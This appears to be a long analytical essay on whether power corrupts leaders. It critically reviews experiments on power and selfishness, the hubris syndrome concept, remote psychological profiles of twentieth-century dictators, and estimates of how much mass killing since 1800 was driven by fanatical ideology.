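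Revealing and releasing often go together, since character shows most clearly when nobody can punish bad behaviour. If power only released the mayor's dishonesty, bringing back the auditor should improve their behaviour at once, whereas a corrupted mayor may stay dishonest even after leaving office. The best safeguard is careful screening by voters if power reveals character, stronger courts and audits if it releases bad behaviour, and short terms if it corrupts.

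### Kipnis and his 28 managers

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers remotely in a simulated job. Half had formal powers, such as giving raises, cutting pay and transferring staff, and the other half could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the students with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them, or 16 per cent.

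That figure is less striking than it sounds, because the other students could use only persuasion. The students' opinions of their workers are better evidence. Students with formal powers rated their workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they thought of that worker. Students without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, 35 per cent of the students with powers said yes, compared with 79 per cent of the others. With 14 students in each group, that is about 5 against 11, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in twenty.

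MacLellan tried to repeat Kipnis's experiment with business and international development students. Those who had formal power used it in only one of 16 attempts. This was a small pilot for an undergraduate thesis, but the difference from Kipnis's 84 per cent is too large to be due to chance alone. MacLellan suggests that blatant use of power has become less acceptable among managers. If so, what people do with power depends partly on what they think others will tolerate.

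### Making people feel powerful

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed a general theory of how power affects people in *Power, Approach and Inhibition* (2000, journal version 2003). They argued that people with little power depend on others who can punish them, so they watch for threats, pay attention to other people's interests, think before acting and hold back. People with a lot of power have more to gain and less to fear, so they notice rewards, trust quick judgements and act on impulse. This is mainly a theory of release, but it allows for some corruption, because someone who stops paying attention to other people's interests may stop noticing the harm they do.

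Psychologists have tested such ideas by asking people to recall a time when they had power over someone. In one experiment, participants drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Those made to feel powerful in this way were more likely than the others to draw it so that it read correctly from their own point of view and backwards to anyone facing them. Adam Galinsky and his colleagues took this as a sign that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective.

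Experiments that ask people to remember having power are a weak test of what holding it does to them. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) defines power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others, and a memory provides neither. Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. Many of the experiments were also small. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes one from 2003 that divided 66 people into two groups. With about 33 people in each group, an experiment would detect an effect of average size for social psychology only about four times in ten. Small experiments that do find an effect therefore tend to overestimate its size.

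Other researchers assign people to roles, with mixed results. In 2001 Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park had people exchange emails about a meeting, some as professors and some as students. The "professors" remembered more details of the exchange than the "students", which contradicts the idea that powerful people ignore those below them. People may pay more attention to those they feel responsible for.

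In an article for LSE, the management researcher Trevor Foulk described an experiment in which employees did their normal jobs on ordinary days and on "power days", when the researchers had made them feel powerful. On power days they reported treating their co-workers more abusively, and also felt that others were ruder to them. Differences in character between people can't explain this, because the same people were in both conditions. But the evidence comes from the employees' own reports, and people who feel powerful may just be more willing to admit to bad behaviour.

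### Real money and real followers

Giving people actual control over other people's money avoids most of these problems. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this in two experiments with students at a Swiss business school, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In the first, they randomly made 162 students leaders and gave each either one or three anonymous followers. Each leader made a single choice, and the followers, who sat in the same room, had no say in it.

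| Option | Change for the leader | Total change for the follower or followers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 points | 0 points |
| Generous | −10 | +20 with one follower, +60 with three |
| Selfish | +50 | −60 |
| Very selfish (only for leaders with four options) | +150 | −180 |

Leaders with one follower and three options chose selfishly 39 per cent of the time. This rose to 61 per cent for leaders with three followers and three options, and to 59 per cent for those with one follower and four options. Leaders with three followers and four options chose selfishly 78 per cent of the time.

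The researchers assigned power at random, so power must have caused the difference. Release from punishment can't be the reason, since nobody could punish any of the leaders. The researchers propose that power reduces the discomfort of breaking a social norm. In their model, each unit a leader takes beyond what others consider fair brings a gain of *l* and discomfort worth θ. The leader takes more whenever *l* is greater than θ, and θ falls as power grows. For example, a leader who gains 1 franc per unit and feels 1.20 francs' worth of discomfort will be fair, but if power reduces the discomfort to 0.80 francs, the same leader will take as much as possible.

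A simpler explanation is that the leaders didn't change. If breaking the norm causes the same discomfort however much a leader takes, equal to losing 100 points, a leader would turn down a gain of 50 points but accept one of 150, which was available only to leaders with the fourth option. Also, a single follower lost 60 points from the selfish choice, while three followers lost 20 points each, which may have seemed less cruel.

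The second experiment, with 168 leaders, was a harder test. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent endorsed the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. Every leader began with one follower and three options. Seventy-two leaders, chosen at random, received two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third.

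Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option in the vote, 47 per cent of those with low power never used it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 per cent, while for low-power leaders it stayed at around 14 per cent. The first increase, after leaders gained two followers, narrowly missed statistical significance, but the second, after they gained the more lucrative option, was clear. Temptation therefore probably explains much of the effect, although many of these leaders broke a rule they had publicly been told their group supported.

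In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two kinds of power and also measured how leaders reasoned about moral questions. Leaders with power over more followers relied less on moral principles. This is better evidence that power corrupts than the choices about money are, because it suggests that power affected how people thought as well as what they could gain.

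### Who changes most

Bendahan and colleagues measured honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks before their second experiment. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but power increased their selfishness about as much as everyone else's. The experiment had 168 leaders, so it could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of honesty.

The researchers also measured testosterone in the students' saliva. Power made leaders more selfish whether their testosterone was low or high, but the estimated effect was more than twice as large at one standard deviation above the mean as at one standard deviation below it. Men had over five times as much testosterone as women, so this difference could easily have reflected sex instead. The results were essentially the same when the researchers controlled for sex and when they modelled men and women as separate groups.

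Mead et al. (2018) reasoned that if narcissism links power to corruption, power should inflate narcissism most in people with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that power increased the exploitative, entitled part of narcissism, and that the danger lies in giving power to those who want it most. If this is right, selection and corruption reinforce each other, because the people most eager to compete for office would also be the ones it changes most.

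Other researchers found that some people behave better with power. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to study moral identity, or how important being moral is to a person's self-image. Feeling powerful was linked to more selfish behaviour only in people with a weak moral identity, and to less selfish behaviour in people with a strong one. MacLellan describes a similar experiment from 2001 in which students divided work between themselves and absent partners. Students who generally expected a return for their favours gave more of the work to their partners, while those who felt responsible for others took more of it themselves.

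These results favour the view that power reveals character, but they are hard to reconcile with the finding on honesty. One possible reason is that Bendahan and colleagues offered their leaders a large gain for behaving badly. Someone who is proud of being moral may act generously when it costs little and still behave badly when there is more to gain.

The kind of power may matter as well. Promotion usually gives people more control over others and over their own lives, including when they work and what they work on. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* (2018), by Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues, attributes the antisocial effects, including aggression and a tendency to exploit people, to power over others rather than personal control. If that holds for rulers, an insecure dictator has the worst combination, because he has enormous power over his subjects but little control over whether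 his own generals kill him.

### Hubris syndrome

David Owen trained as a neurologist before becoming Britain's foreign secretary in the late 1970s. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that long periods of great power can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms, including contempt for others, excessive self-confidence, loss of contact with reality and a habit of seeing the world as a place for self-glorification.

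Owen and Davidson considered five of the symptoms unique to the syndrome:

- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation
- speaking of oneself in the third person or as "we"
- being certain that history or God will vindicate one's decisions
- being restless, reckless and impulsive
- letting a conviction of moral rightness override questions of cost and practicality

A leader needs at least three of the 14 symptoms, including one of these five, and must have developed them after gaining power. Leaders with a history of major depression do not qualify.

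Much of Owen's evidence came from his own published assessments of George W. Bush and Tony Blair and their decision to invade Iraq. He acknowledged that he was writing with little historical distance. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister from 1916 to 1922, is an older example. He was widely praised as the man who won the First World War, but by 1921 he was interfering in his ministers' work, and his colleagues complained of his arrogance. Owen also saw strong signs of the syndrome in Richard Nixon, especially after his landslide re-election in 1972. But Nixon is a poor example of the presidency changing a person, because his opponents had called him "Tricky Dick" since his 1950 Senate campaign. He also suffered from depression, which could rule out the diagnosis.

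The criteria are easy to meet. Suppose an observer wrongly sees each symptom in one in ten normal leaders, independently of the other symptoms. About 13 per cent of normal leaders would meet the criteria. If the observer wrongly saw each symptom in one in five, 47 per cent would meet them. Freedman (2011), in *Mental states and political decisions*, argues that several symptoms are matters of opinion, and that people judge them by how a decision turned out. Margaret Thatcher took a big gamble when she sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982. Many people remember her as bold because Britain won, but they might call her reckless if the fleet had been defeated.

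The syndrome also overlaps with narcissism. Seven of its 14 symptoms are criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and two more come from the antisocial and histrionic personality disorders. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, Owen (2010) repeated that he and Davidson did not know exactly how the syndrome and narcissism are related.

Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, thinks the time of onset can separate hubris syndrome from personality disorders. Personality disorders begin by early adulthood, whereas hubris syndrome begins after someone gains power. Selten argues that most affected leaders must have functioned well before, because it is hard to win elections while showing open contempt for others. But research on first impressions at work suggests that narcissists can be very charming for as long as they need to be, so a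 biographer may mistake the point where they stop for a change in personality.

Owen says that the syndrome tends to fade when the leader loses power, which would fit the view that power brings out existing traits better than the view that it corrupts people lastingly. Selten disagrees, citing anecdotes of former leaders who remained unable to criticise themselves. He knows of no study that has systematically followed the syndrome's course.

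Some researchers look for signs of hubris in speech, which they can study without a leader's cooperation. They count how often leaders say "we", "us" and "our" compared with "I", "me" and "my", and have found a higher ratio in leaders they consider hubristic. *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (2022) applies this method to the spontaneous speech of Hungary's prime ministers. The argument is partly circular, since speaking as "we" is already considered a symptom of hubris. A leader may also say "we" more often because they are speaking for a government.

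### Measuring people before and after

To show that holding power changes personality, researchers need to test the same people before and after they gain power, along with similar people who never gain it. The fourteen-year study of American graduates already includes the earlier scores. Repeating the questionnaires after some of the graduates had been promoted would show whether their scores had changed more than their classmates' had.

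*Paranoia as an Antecedent and Consequence of Getting Ahead in Organizations* takes this approach to suspicion at work. It measures paranoid thoughts and how many people someone manages at different times, to test whether suspicious people gain more subordinates and whether gaining subordinates makes people more suspicious. Even this design can't fully rule out other causes, because employers don't promote people at random. Someone may be promoted because they were already becoming more ruthless.

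Close elections would allow a fairer comparison. Candidates who win by a few hundred votes should be much like those who lose by a few hundred votes, so if their personalities differ five years later, holding office is the likely reason. Politicians would have to agree to take part, and Selten expects people with hubris syndrome to refuse. He suggests recruiting successful young politicians before they reach high office, and having experts observe heads of government who have already served eight to ten years.

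### From an hour in a laboratory to decades in office

The experiments make it likely that power without accountability leads many ordinary people to take more for themselves. They provide much weaker evidence that it changes people permanently, and almost no evidence about cruelty. The leaders in Bendahan's experiment gained money by making others poorer, which requires indifference to other people's losses but not pleasure in them.

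The experiments also can't show whether people get worse the longer they rule. In the second Swiss experiment, the high-power leaders became more selfish only as the researchers gave them more power. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that dark traits are fairly stable across a lifetime, which would limit how much holding power could change them. But that research is mostly on people with ordinary amounts of power.

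Dictators also face influences that laboratory studies don't reproduce. Freedman points out that supreme leaders become isolated from the effects of their decisions and surround themselves with sycophants. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain from starving villages based on those reports. Such misinformation can make a ruler more dangerous even if his character never changes. A ruler whom nobody has contradicted for many years may also lose the ability to tell when he is wrong.

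Histories of individual rulers are hard to interpret. When Robert Mugabe became Zimbabwe's prime minister in 1980, he called for reconciliation with the white minority. In 1983 he sent an army brigade into Matabeleland, where it killed thousands of civilians, most of them from an ethnic group that supported his main rival. Many people describe him as a liberator whom decades in power corrupted, but the killings came too early for long rule to explain them. They suggest that he was already willing to use mass violence when he took office. Kim found that revolutionary leaders became more likely to begin a mass killing after about six years in power. Power may have made those leaders worse, or the more ruthless leaders may have been more likely to last that long.

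## Were the worst dictators psychopaths, narcissists or sadists?

Psychologists have no test results for Hitler, Stalin or Mao, so anyone who calls one of them a psychopath is judging from a distance. A psychiatrist or biographer can form an opinion from a leader's letters and the memoirs of people around him. Shaw (2003), in *Saddam Hussein*, used the Iraqi dictator's speeches and interviews during the 1990 Gulf Crisis. Researchers can also ask people who knew the leader, or have studied him for years, to fill in a standard questionnaire about him. Nai and Lilienfeld similarly asked experts to rate election candidates and American presidents.

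### Profiles and questionnaires

In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency, received two psychological reports on Hitler. The psychoanalyst Walter Langer called him a neurotic bordering on psychotic. The psychologist Henry Murray placed his overall personality in the "normal range", with heavy qualifications, but also thought he had all the classic symptoms of schizophrenia. Both correctly predicted that he would kill himself.

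Coolidge, Davis and Segal (2007), in *Understanding Madmen*, tried to replace individual opinions with a 225-item questionnaire on personality disorders and other conditions. They wrote to 19 academics who had studied Hitler for at least ten years, and five completed the questionnaire. One who declined said too many of the answers would be guesses. The researchers asked for a description of Hitler before he became chancellor at 43, to exclude the effects of power and possible drug use later in life.

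*Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009) compared ratings of Hitler with ratings of Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il. Eleven Iraqis rated Saddam, and according to the researchers they had known him intimately for a median of 24 years. A single South Korean psychiatrist, who had published on North Korean politics, rated Kim.

| Scale | Hitler (5 raters) | Saddam Hussein (11 raters) | Kim Jong-il (1 rater) |
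|---|---|---|---|
| Sadistic | 76 | 81 | 81 |
| Paranoid | 78 | 79 | 78 |
| Antisocial | 78 | 77 | 74 |
| Narcissistic | 77 | 74 | 76 |
| Dependent | 55 | 68 | 62 |

The average person scores 50 on each scale, the standard deviation is 10, and 70 or more may indicate a disorder. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in a thousand would score 81 or higher.

All three men scored highest on the same six of the questionnaire's 14 personality scales: the first four in the table, plus schizoid (cold and detached) and schizotypal (odd in beliefs and manner). Two lists of six picked at random from 14 would match only one time in 3,003, so the match is not luck. But raters who shared an idea of what a tyrant is like would produce the same match even if the three men were not alike.

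The raters may also have scored these men high on everything out of general dislike. Each dictator's 14 scores were all above average. Saddam's raters gave him 68 for dependent personality disorder, a submissive need to be looked after, which is hard to believe of a man who was president of Iraq for 24 years. The studies had no comparison group, such as other leaders rated by the same people, so it is unclear how much dislike raised the scores.

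The five historians' ratings of Hitler's personality had a median correlation of .55 with one another, and one historian barely agreed with three of the others. The Iraqis' average agreement was .57. Coolidge and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove accuracy.

Their least convincing conclusion is that Hitler probably had paranoid schizophrenia. His average on the schizophrenia scale was 69, just below the cut-off, and one rater gave him 54. Millions of people shared his false belief in a Jewish conspiracy, and psychiatrists don't normally count a belief that is common in someone's culture as a delusion. Jerrold Post, who profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, thought Saddam was a malignant narcissist but not mad, and History News Network quotes him calling Saddam a "judicious political calculator".

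### Why tyrants go too far

Glad's *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002) used malignant narcissism to explain why tyrants so often damage their own position after winning power. She defined a tyrant as someone who rules without law, for his own benefit, and with extreme cruelty. She surveyed ancient examples, then examined Hitler, Stalin and Saddam closely. A blog post by Talentcel and Narcissism Research, *Part 2; Narcissism and Deliberate Withholding*, reprints long passages of her article.

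On Glad's account, a malignant narcissist has some advantages while he is rising, especially in chaotic times, and his limited power keeps his fantasies in check. Once his position is secure, he loses touch with reality and begins to act on those fantasies. His policies then go wrong, and he becomes more paranoid and erratic. In 1941, for example, Stalin dismissed warnings from his own spies, Churchill and even the German ambassador in Moscow that Germany would invade. He had also ordered border fortifications partly dismantled. Machiavelli advised rulers to limit their cruelty after securing power, but Glad's tyrants did not do so.

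Her definition of a tyrant already includes extreme cruelty, so the cruelty of her tyrants is not a new finding. Her findings of grandiosity and a weakening grasp of reality are more informative because the definition doesn't include them, but three men she selected can't show how many autocrats follow this path. Going too far also doesn't always end a tyrant's rule, since Stalin died in office. An article from the Hoover Institution treats his methods as a playbook for staying in power. If that is right, much of his cruelty was a way to keep power rather than a psychological symptom.

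### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Hitler's grandiosity is easy to document. In 1939, after Czechoslovakia surrendered, he called himself the greatest German in history. The evidence for sadism is thinner than the story of the filmed hangings suggests. That story depends on Albert Speer, who spent his later life trying to improve his reputation. Nicolaus von Below, Hitler's air force adjutant, recalled that Hitler took no interest in photographs of the executions. Historians know of no visit by Hitler to an extermination camp, though he could have gone whenever he liked.

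Hitler was capable of attachment. Eduard Bloch, the Jewish doctor who treated his dying mother in 1907, wrote that he had never seen anyone so overcome with grief. After Germany annexed Austria, Hitler let Bloch live under Gestapo protection until he emigrated. A textbook psychopath has shallow feelings, which does not fit this behavior, although someone can love his mother and still care nothing for strangers.

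The best evidence about Stalin is in the Soviet archives. Glad, citing the historian Robert Conquest, writes that Stalin approved 3,167 death sentences on one day in December 1937 and then watched a film. Many of the execution lists survive with his signature, so the evidence that he approved them does not depend on a hostile witness. The lists are strong evidence that he was callous, but not that he enjoyed the killing, and Molotov signed more of them than Stalin did.

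Glad also repeats a story that Stalin laughed helplessly at an impression of Zinoviev begging for mercy on the way to his execution. The story comes from Alexander Orlov, a secret police officer who defected in 1938. Orlov was in Spain when the performance supposedly took place, so he can only have heard about it secondhand. Stalin's daughter, Svetlana Alliluyeva, remembered that he played games with her and wrote her funny notes when she was small. She also said that once he decided an old friend had betrayed him, the past ceased to exist for him.

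The sources on Mao are the most disputed. Althaus and Baumann write that he took pleasure in watching torture, citing *Mao: The Unknown Story* by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. Andrew Nathan, a specialist in Chinese politics, objected that many of that book's discoveries come from sources nobody else can check. Other scholars published their criticisms in a collection called *Was Mao Really a Monster?*

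In his history of the Great Leap Forward, Frank Dikötter quotes Mao as saying in 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics such as Anthony Garnaut argue that Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects.

Better-documented episodes suggest callousness and an inability to accept criticism. In 1951 Mao suggested that the authorities execute about one person in every thousand during a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries". In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against others who shared Peng's views. The famine continued for about two more years.

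Neither episode suggests that Mao enjoyed other people's suffering. He also tended to disgrace his rivals, whereas Stalin had his shot. Mao purged Deng Xiaoping twice and left him alive, although Liu Shaoqi, once his chosen successor, died in custody after severe mistreatment.

### Hindsight, witnesses and the Goldwater rule

Hindsight affects every judgement of these men. Coolidge and colleagues admit that their historians probably could not separate Hitler before 1933 from the man he became. According to Al Majalla's *Saddam Hussein*, a British report from 1969 described Saddam as a "presentable young man" who might mellow with responsibility. If he had died in 1970, few people would have looked for signs of tyranny in his childhood.

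Witnesses also have reasons to distort the record. Courtiers flatter a dictator while he lives, and after his death men such as Speer and Khrushchev could shift blame onto him. Exiles often have grievances, even if justified ones. Documents that a ruler wrote or signed are therefore better evidence than stories about his private pleasures, so callousness is much easier to establish than sadism.

Psychiatrists face a further restriction. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association declared it unethical for members to give a professional opinion on a public figure without an examination and the person's consent. The rule followed a 1964 survey by an American magazine, in which more than a thousand psychiatrists who had never examined Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, said he was psychologically unfit for office. Goldwater successfully sued the magazine. The rule does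 not bind historians, or psychologists such as Coolidge and Segal.

The Goldwater rule against diagnosing public figures without examining them is mainly about ethics, but diagnosis at a distance also easily becomes circular. Immelman (2003), in *Psychological Profile of Saddam Hussein*, wrote that Saddam's lack of empathy permitted him to commit atrocities, yet much of the evidence for that lack of empathy is the atrocities themselves. Explaining mass killing by a dictator's personality requires evidence of that personality from other parts of his life. An examination would not always settle the question, since a manipulative person can lie to an interviewer.

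### What happens when a leader dies

Even an accurate diagnosis would matter little if anyone else in the same position would have done the same things. Comparing countries before and after a change of leader is a poor test of this, because leaders often fall when things are already going badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is more or less random. They left out assassinations, which may be a response to events. For the remaining 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000, they compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

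In these countries, growth varied from year to year with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Chance alone would then give the difference between two five-year averages a standard deviation of 3.8 points, or a variance of 14.4. Around the leaders' deaths, the variance was 31 per cent higher, an extra 4.5. If this came from replacing one leader with another of unrelated quality, each leader accounts for half of it, a variance of 2.25 and so a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A leader one standard deviation better than average would therefore add about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. One of the researchers' two statistical tests narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the other passed it.

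The effect came from autocracies. Growth changed by much more than chance would explain after the deaths of 29 autocrats, and the same calculation gives 2.1 points a year. There was no detectable change after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. Among the autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties, though only nine of the deaths were there.

China is their best-known example. Growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after his death. Over 25 years, growth of 1.7 per cent raises income by about half, while growth of 5.9 per cent quadruples it.

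The study is good evidence that it matters who runs an autocracy, but it did not measure personality. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero, so the autocrats who died were not generally worse than their successors. A leader's time in office did not predict whether growth would improve after his death, which is some evidence against the idea that rulers steadily get worse.

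Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders died. This finding is more relevant to mass violence than their finding on growth, but wars are so rare that 57 deaths might be too few to show a real effect.

Judging a particular ruler in this way is harder still. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. A country's growth rate can change after a leader's death for many reasons, so even the contrast in growth before and after Mao's death is only suggestive.

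### Stalin and Khrushchev

The Soviet Union offers a closer comparison because the party and its official ideology stayed much the same after Stalin died. According to their own records, the police shot about 680,000 people for political offences in 1937 and 1938. Fear of a coup might explain the killing of generals and party leaders, but most of the dead were ordinary people, including peasants and members of ethnic minorities, who could not have staged one. Nothing on this scale happened under Khrushchev, although his troops killed thousands when they crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

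Stalin and Khrushchev also handled food shortages differently. In 1932 and 1933, while millions starved, Stalin's government exported more than three million tonnes of grain. After the harvest failed in 1963, Khrushchev's government bought around ten million tonnes abroad. The Soviet Union was richer by then and had gold to spend, but Stalin could have stopped the exports.

Mass repression began to ease before Khrushchev took full control. Within a month of Stalin's death, the new leaders had announced an amnesty for more than a million prisoners and dropped a case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom Stalin had accused of plotting murder. The speed of the change suggests that Stalin personally kept much of the repression going. His successors don't seem to have been gentle people. Beria, who proposed the amnesty, had overseen mass executions, and Khrushchev had taken part in the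 purges. But they all had an interest in ending a system that could kill any of them.

Of Stalin, Mao and Hitler, Stalin is the best case for the claim that a malevolent leader made an atrocity far worse. Mao's case is mostly about callousness and pride, since the famine killed far more people than any violence he might have enjoyed. Hitler's case depends on whether someone else would have carried out the Holocaust. Coolidge and colleagues contrast Milton Himmelfarb, who wrote the 1984 essay "No Hitler, no Holocaust", with Daniel Goldhagen, who thought German antisemitism was so strong that another leader could have done the same. Antisemitism had existed in Germany for centuries without leading to genocide, which favours Himmelfarb's view. But even if Hitler was indispensable, his hatred of Jews may have mattered more than his narcissism or any enjoyment of cruelty.

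## How much of the worst mass killing was driven by fanatical ideology?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 69 per cent of deaths in the largest episodes of mass violence since 1800 to fanatical movements and regimes, and the share remains a majority under most reasonable changes to the method. But the figure measures how often fanatics were involved, and some of their victims would probably have died anyway in wars or purges with other motives. Political scientists also disagree about whether ideology gives leaders their goals or mainly helps them justify killing they want for other reasons.

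### Counting 116 atrocities

David Althaus and his co-authors listed 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 per cent, while the other 106 average about 800,000 each. The estimated share driven by fanatical ideology therefore depends mainly on judgements about a few of the largest events.

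One analysis counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst events. These include Stalin's and Mao's regimes, the Second World War and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which a self-proclaimed messiah led a holy war and more than 20 million people died. The two exceptions are King Leopold II's rule of the Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed, and the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between great powers.

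They define a major driver as one of the handful of most important causes. That is a fairly low bar, because political instability, old grievances, a struggle for power and the leader's personality can all be major drivers of the same event. They suggest that fanaticism was the single most important cause of only a few atrocities, especially the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution.

They then divided the deaths by motive.

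| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Neither group (by subtraction) | about 39 million | 15% |

These shares are based on the 253 million people killed in events with more than 500,000 deaths, because only those events were sorted into the two groups. They caused 95 per cent of all 266 million deaths, of which 174 million is only 65 per cent. The deaths in neither group presumably come from events with mixed or unclear motives.

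Sorting the same deaths by political system gives a similar result. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost all of private life, account for 60 per cent, other authoritarian regimes for 30 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent. Nearly 80 per cent of the deaths caused by fanatics happened under totalitarian rule, so the count can't separate the effect of the ideology from that of the system. The paper suggests that ideology usually comes first, since people who consider a large part of humanity irredeemably evil cannot accept giving those people votes and legal rights.

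### How far the coding affects the result

Althaus and his co-authors left out famines that they considered unintended, such as those in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the one caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. They counted the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s because the evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse.

They focus on deliberate killing because it reveals terminal preferences, meaning what someone wants for its own sake, and they think these preferences will matter most once technology can prevent famine and disease. This makes sense for forecasting the far future, but it is a poor way to measure the harm fanaticism has already done. Mao did not intend the famine, but the agricultural policies that led to it came from ideological certainty.

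The tolls also differ in what they count. The twentieth-century figures include only deaths from intentional violence, while those for the Taiping Rebellion, the Congo and the Dungan Revolt (a Muslim uprising in north-west China) also include deaths from hunger and disease. The authors estimate that violence directly caused about half the deaths in the two Chinese conflicts.

The effect of such choices is easy to calculate, taking 27.5 million for the Indian famines and 20 million for the Taiping Rebellion.

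| Change to the count | Fanatical share of deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Use all 266 million deaths and treat none of the smaller events as fanatical | 65% |
| Halve the Taiping toll | 67% |
| Add both famines, treating Mao's as fanatical and India's as not | 66% |
| Add both famines, treating neither as fanatical | 56% |
| Make all the unfavourable changes at once | 52% |

The claim that fanatical ideology drove eight of the ten worst events depends more on how the list is compiled. The list has three entries for the Second World War. Counting the war once would leave eight events, six of them fanatical, and make room for two smaller ones. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the fanatical events from eight to seven. Starting the list before 1800 would add the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people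 and were driven mainly by profit.

A more serious weakness is that the authors, who acknowledge that they are not historians, judged the motives themselves. They consider four cases beyond dispute: the Second World War, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Taiping Rebellion. They put the combined toll at more than 100 million. A toll of 100 million would be 55 per cent of deaths in the ten worst events but only about 40 per cent of the 253 million deaths overall. Fanatical ideology therefore accounts for a majority of all deaths only if the toll of these four was higher or if less clear-cut cases are included.

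Even the Taiping Rebellion's death toll cannot be attributed entirely to fanaticism, because the Qing armies that suppressed the rebellion also massacred huge numbers of people, and they were fighting to keep a dynasty in power.

One reader objected that it is circular to select deliberate killings and then find fanaticism behind them. Althaus and his co-authors replied that people also kill deliberately for land, money or power, as Leopold's agents did. That is true, but some circularity remains. One of the three components of their definition of fanaticism is readiness to use any means, including mass killing, and everyone responsible for a deliberate mass killing has shown it. People who know about a massacre may also overestimate the killers' certainty and hatred. *Genocidal Consolidation* (Van der Maat, 2020) raises the same problem about research on radical leaders. Scholars may call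 some communist or supremacist leaders less radical only because they killed fewer people.

Finally, fanaticism can be involved in a death without causing it. Nobody knows what proportion of the 174 million people would have died anyway in conflicts with other motives. If it were a third, fanaticism would account for 116 million deaths, or 46 per cent.

### Mongols, empires and anti-communists

Another reader argued that ending fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, who wanted an empire and did not think his enemies were evil. Althaus and his co-authors answered that Genghis Khan came to believe the supreme deity, Tengri, had given him the right to rule the world, and treated anyone who rejected this right as an enemy. The reader replied that the early Mongol Empire tolerated other religions.

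The reader has the better case under the paper's definition. A belief in a divine mandate is a kind of certainty, but the Mongols usually spared cities that surrendered, which does not fit a division of humanity into good and irredeemably evil. The Mongol conquests happened six centuries before the data begin, so they don't change the 69 per cent figure, but they suggest that it describes the last two centuries, especially the mid-twentieth, better than history as a whole.

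The same reader preferred to explain mass killing by imbalance of power, arguing that Mongol cavalry and European colonisers killed so many people because their victims could not fight back. The reply was that the United States was by far the strongest country from about 1990 to 2015, yet there were few wars between states. But those years also include the Rwandan genocide, in which Hutu militias killed more than half a million Tutsi in a few months. Although nearly all mass killing needs an imbalance of power, the imbalance can't be a sufficient explanation, since most powerful governments don't massacre anyone.

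Western governments that described themselves as defenders of freedom encouraged the killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia. Althaus and his co-authors attribute the killings largely to fanatical anti-communism, whose adherents saw a struggle between good and evil and accepted any means of winning it. They think the Western governments betrayed liberal principles. A critic replied that Marxists excuse communist atrocities in the same way, by saying that the leaders did not live up to communist principles.

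The critic is right that nobody can defend an ideology by disowning its worst followers. But it is reasonable to call extreme anti-communism fanatical. Long before this dispute, genocide researchers had included rigid anti-communist doctrines among the ideologies used to justify eliminating whole groups of people.

### Killing as a strategy

In his dissertation, *Final solutions*, Valentino (2001) studied mass killings in the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Armenia, Nazi Germany, Rwanda, Guatemala and Afghanistan. He concluded that a small group of political or military leaders usually decides on mass killing, often without the active support of the wider society. These leaders use it as a brutal strategy to defeat dangerous threats and solve their most difficult problems. In the book that followed, also called *Final Solutions*, he set the threshold for a mass killing at 50,000 deaths within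 five years, so his account also covers much smaller events than those in the list of 116.

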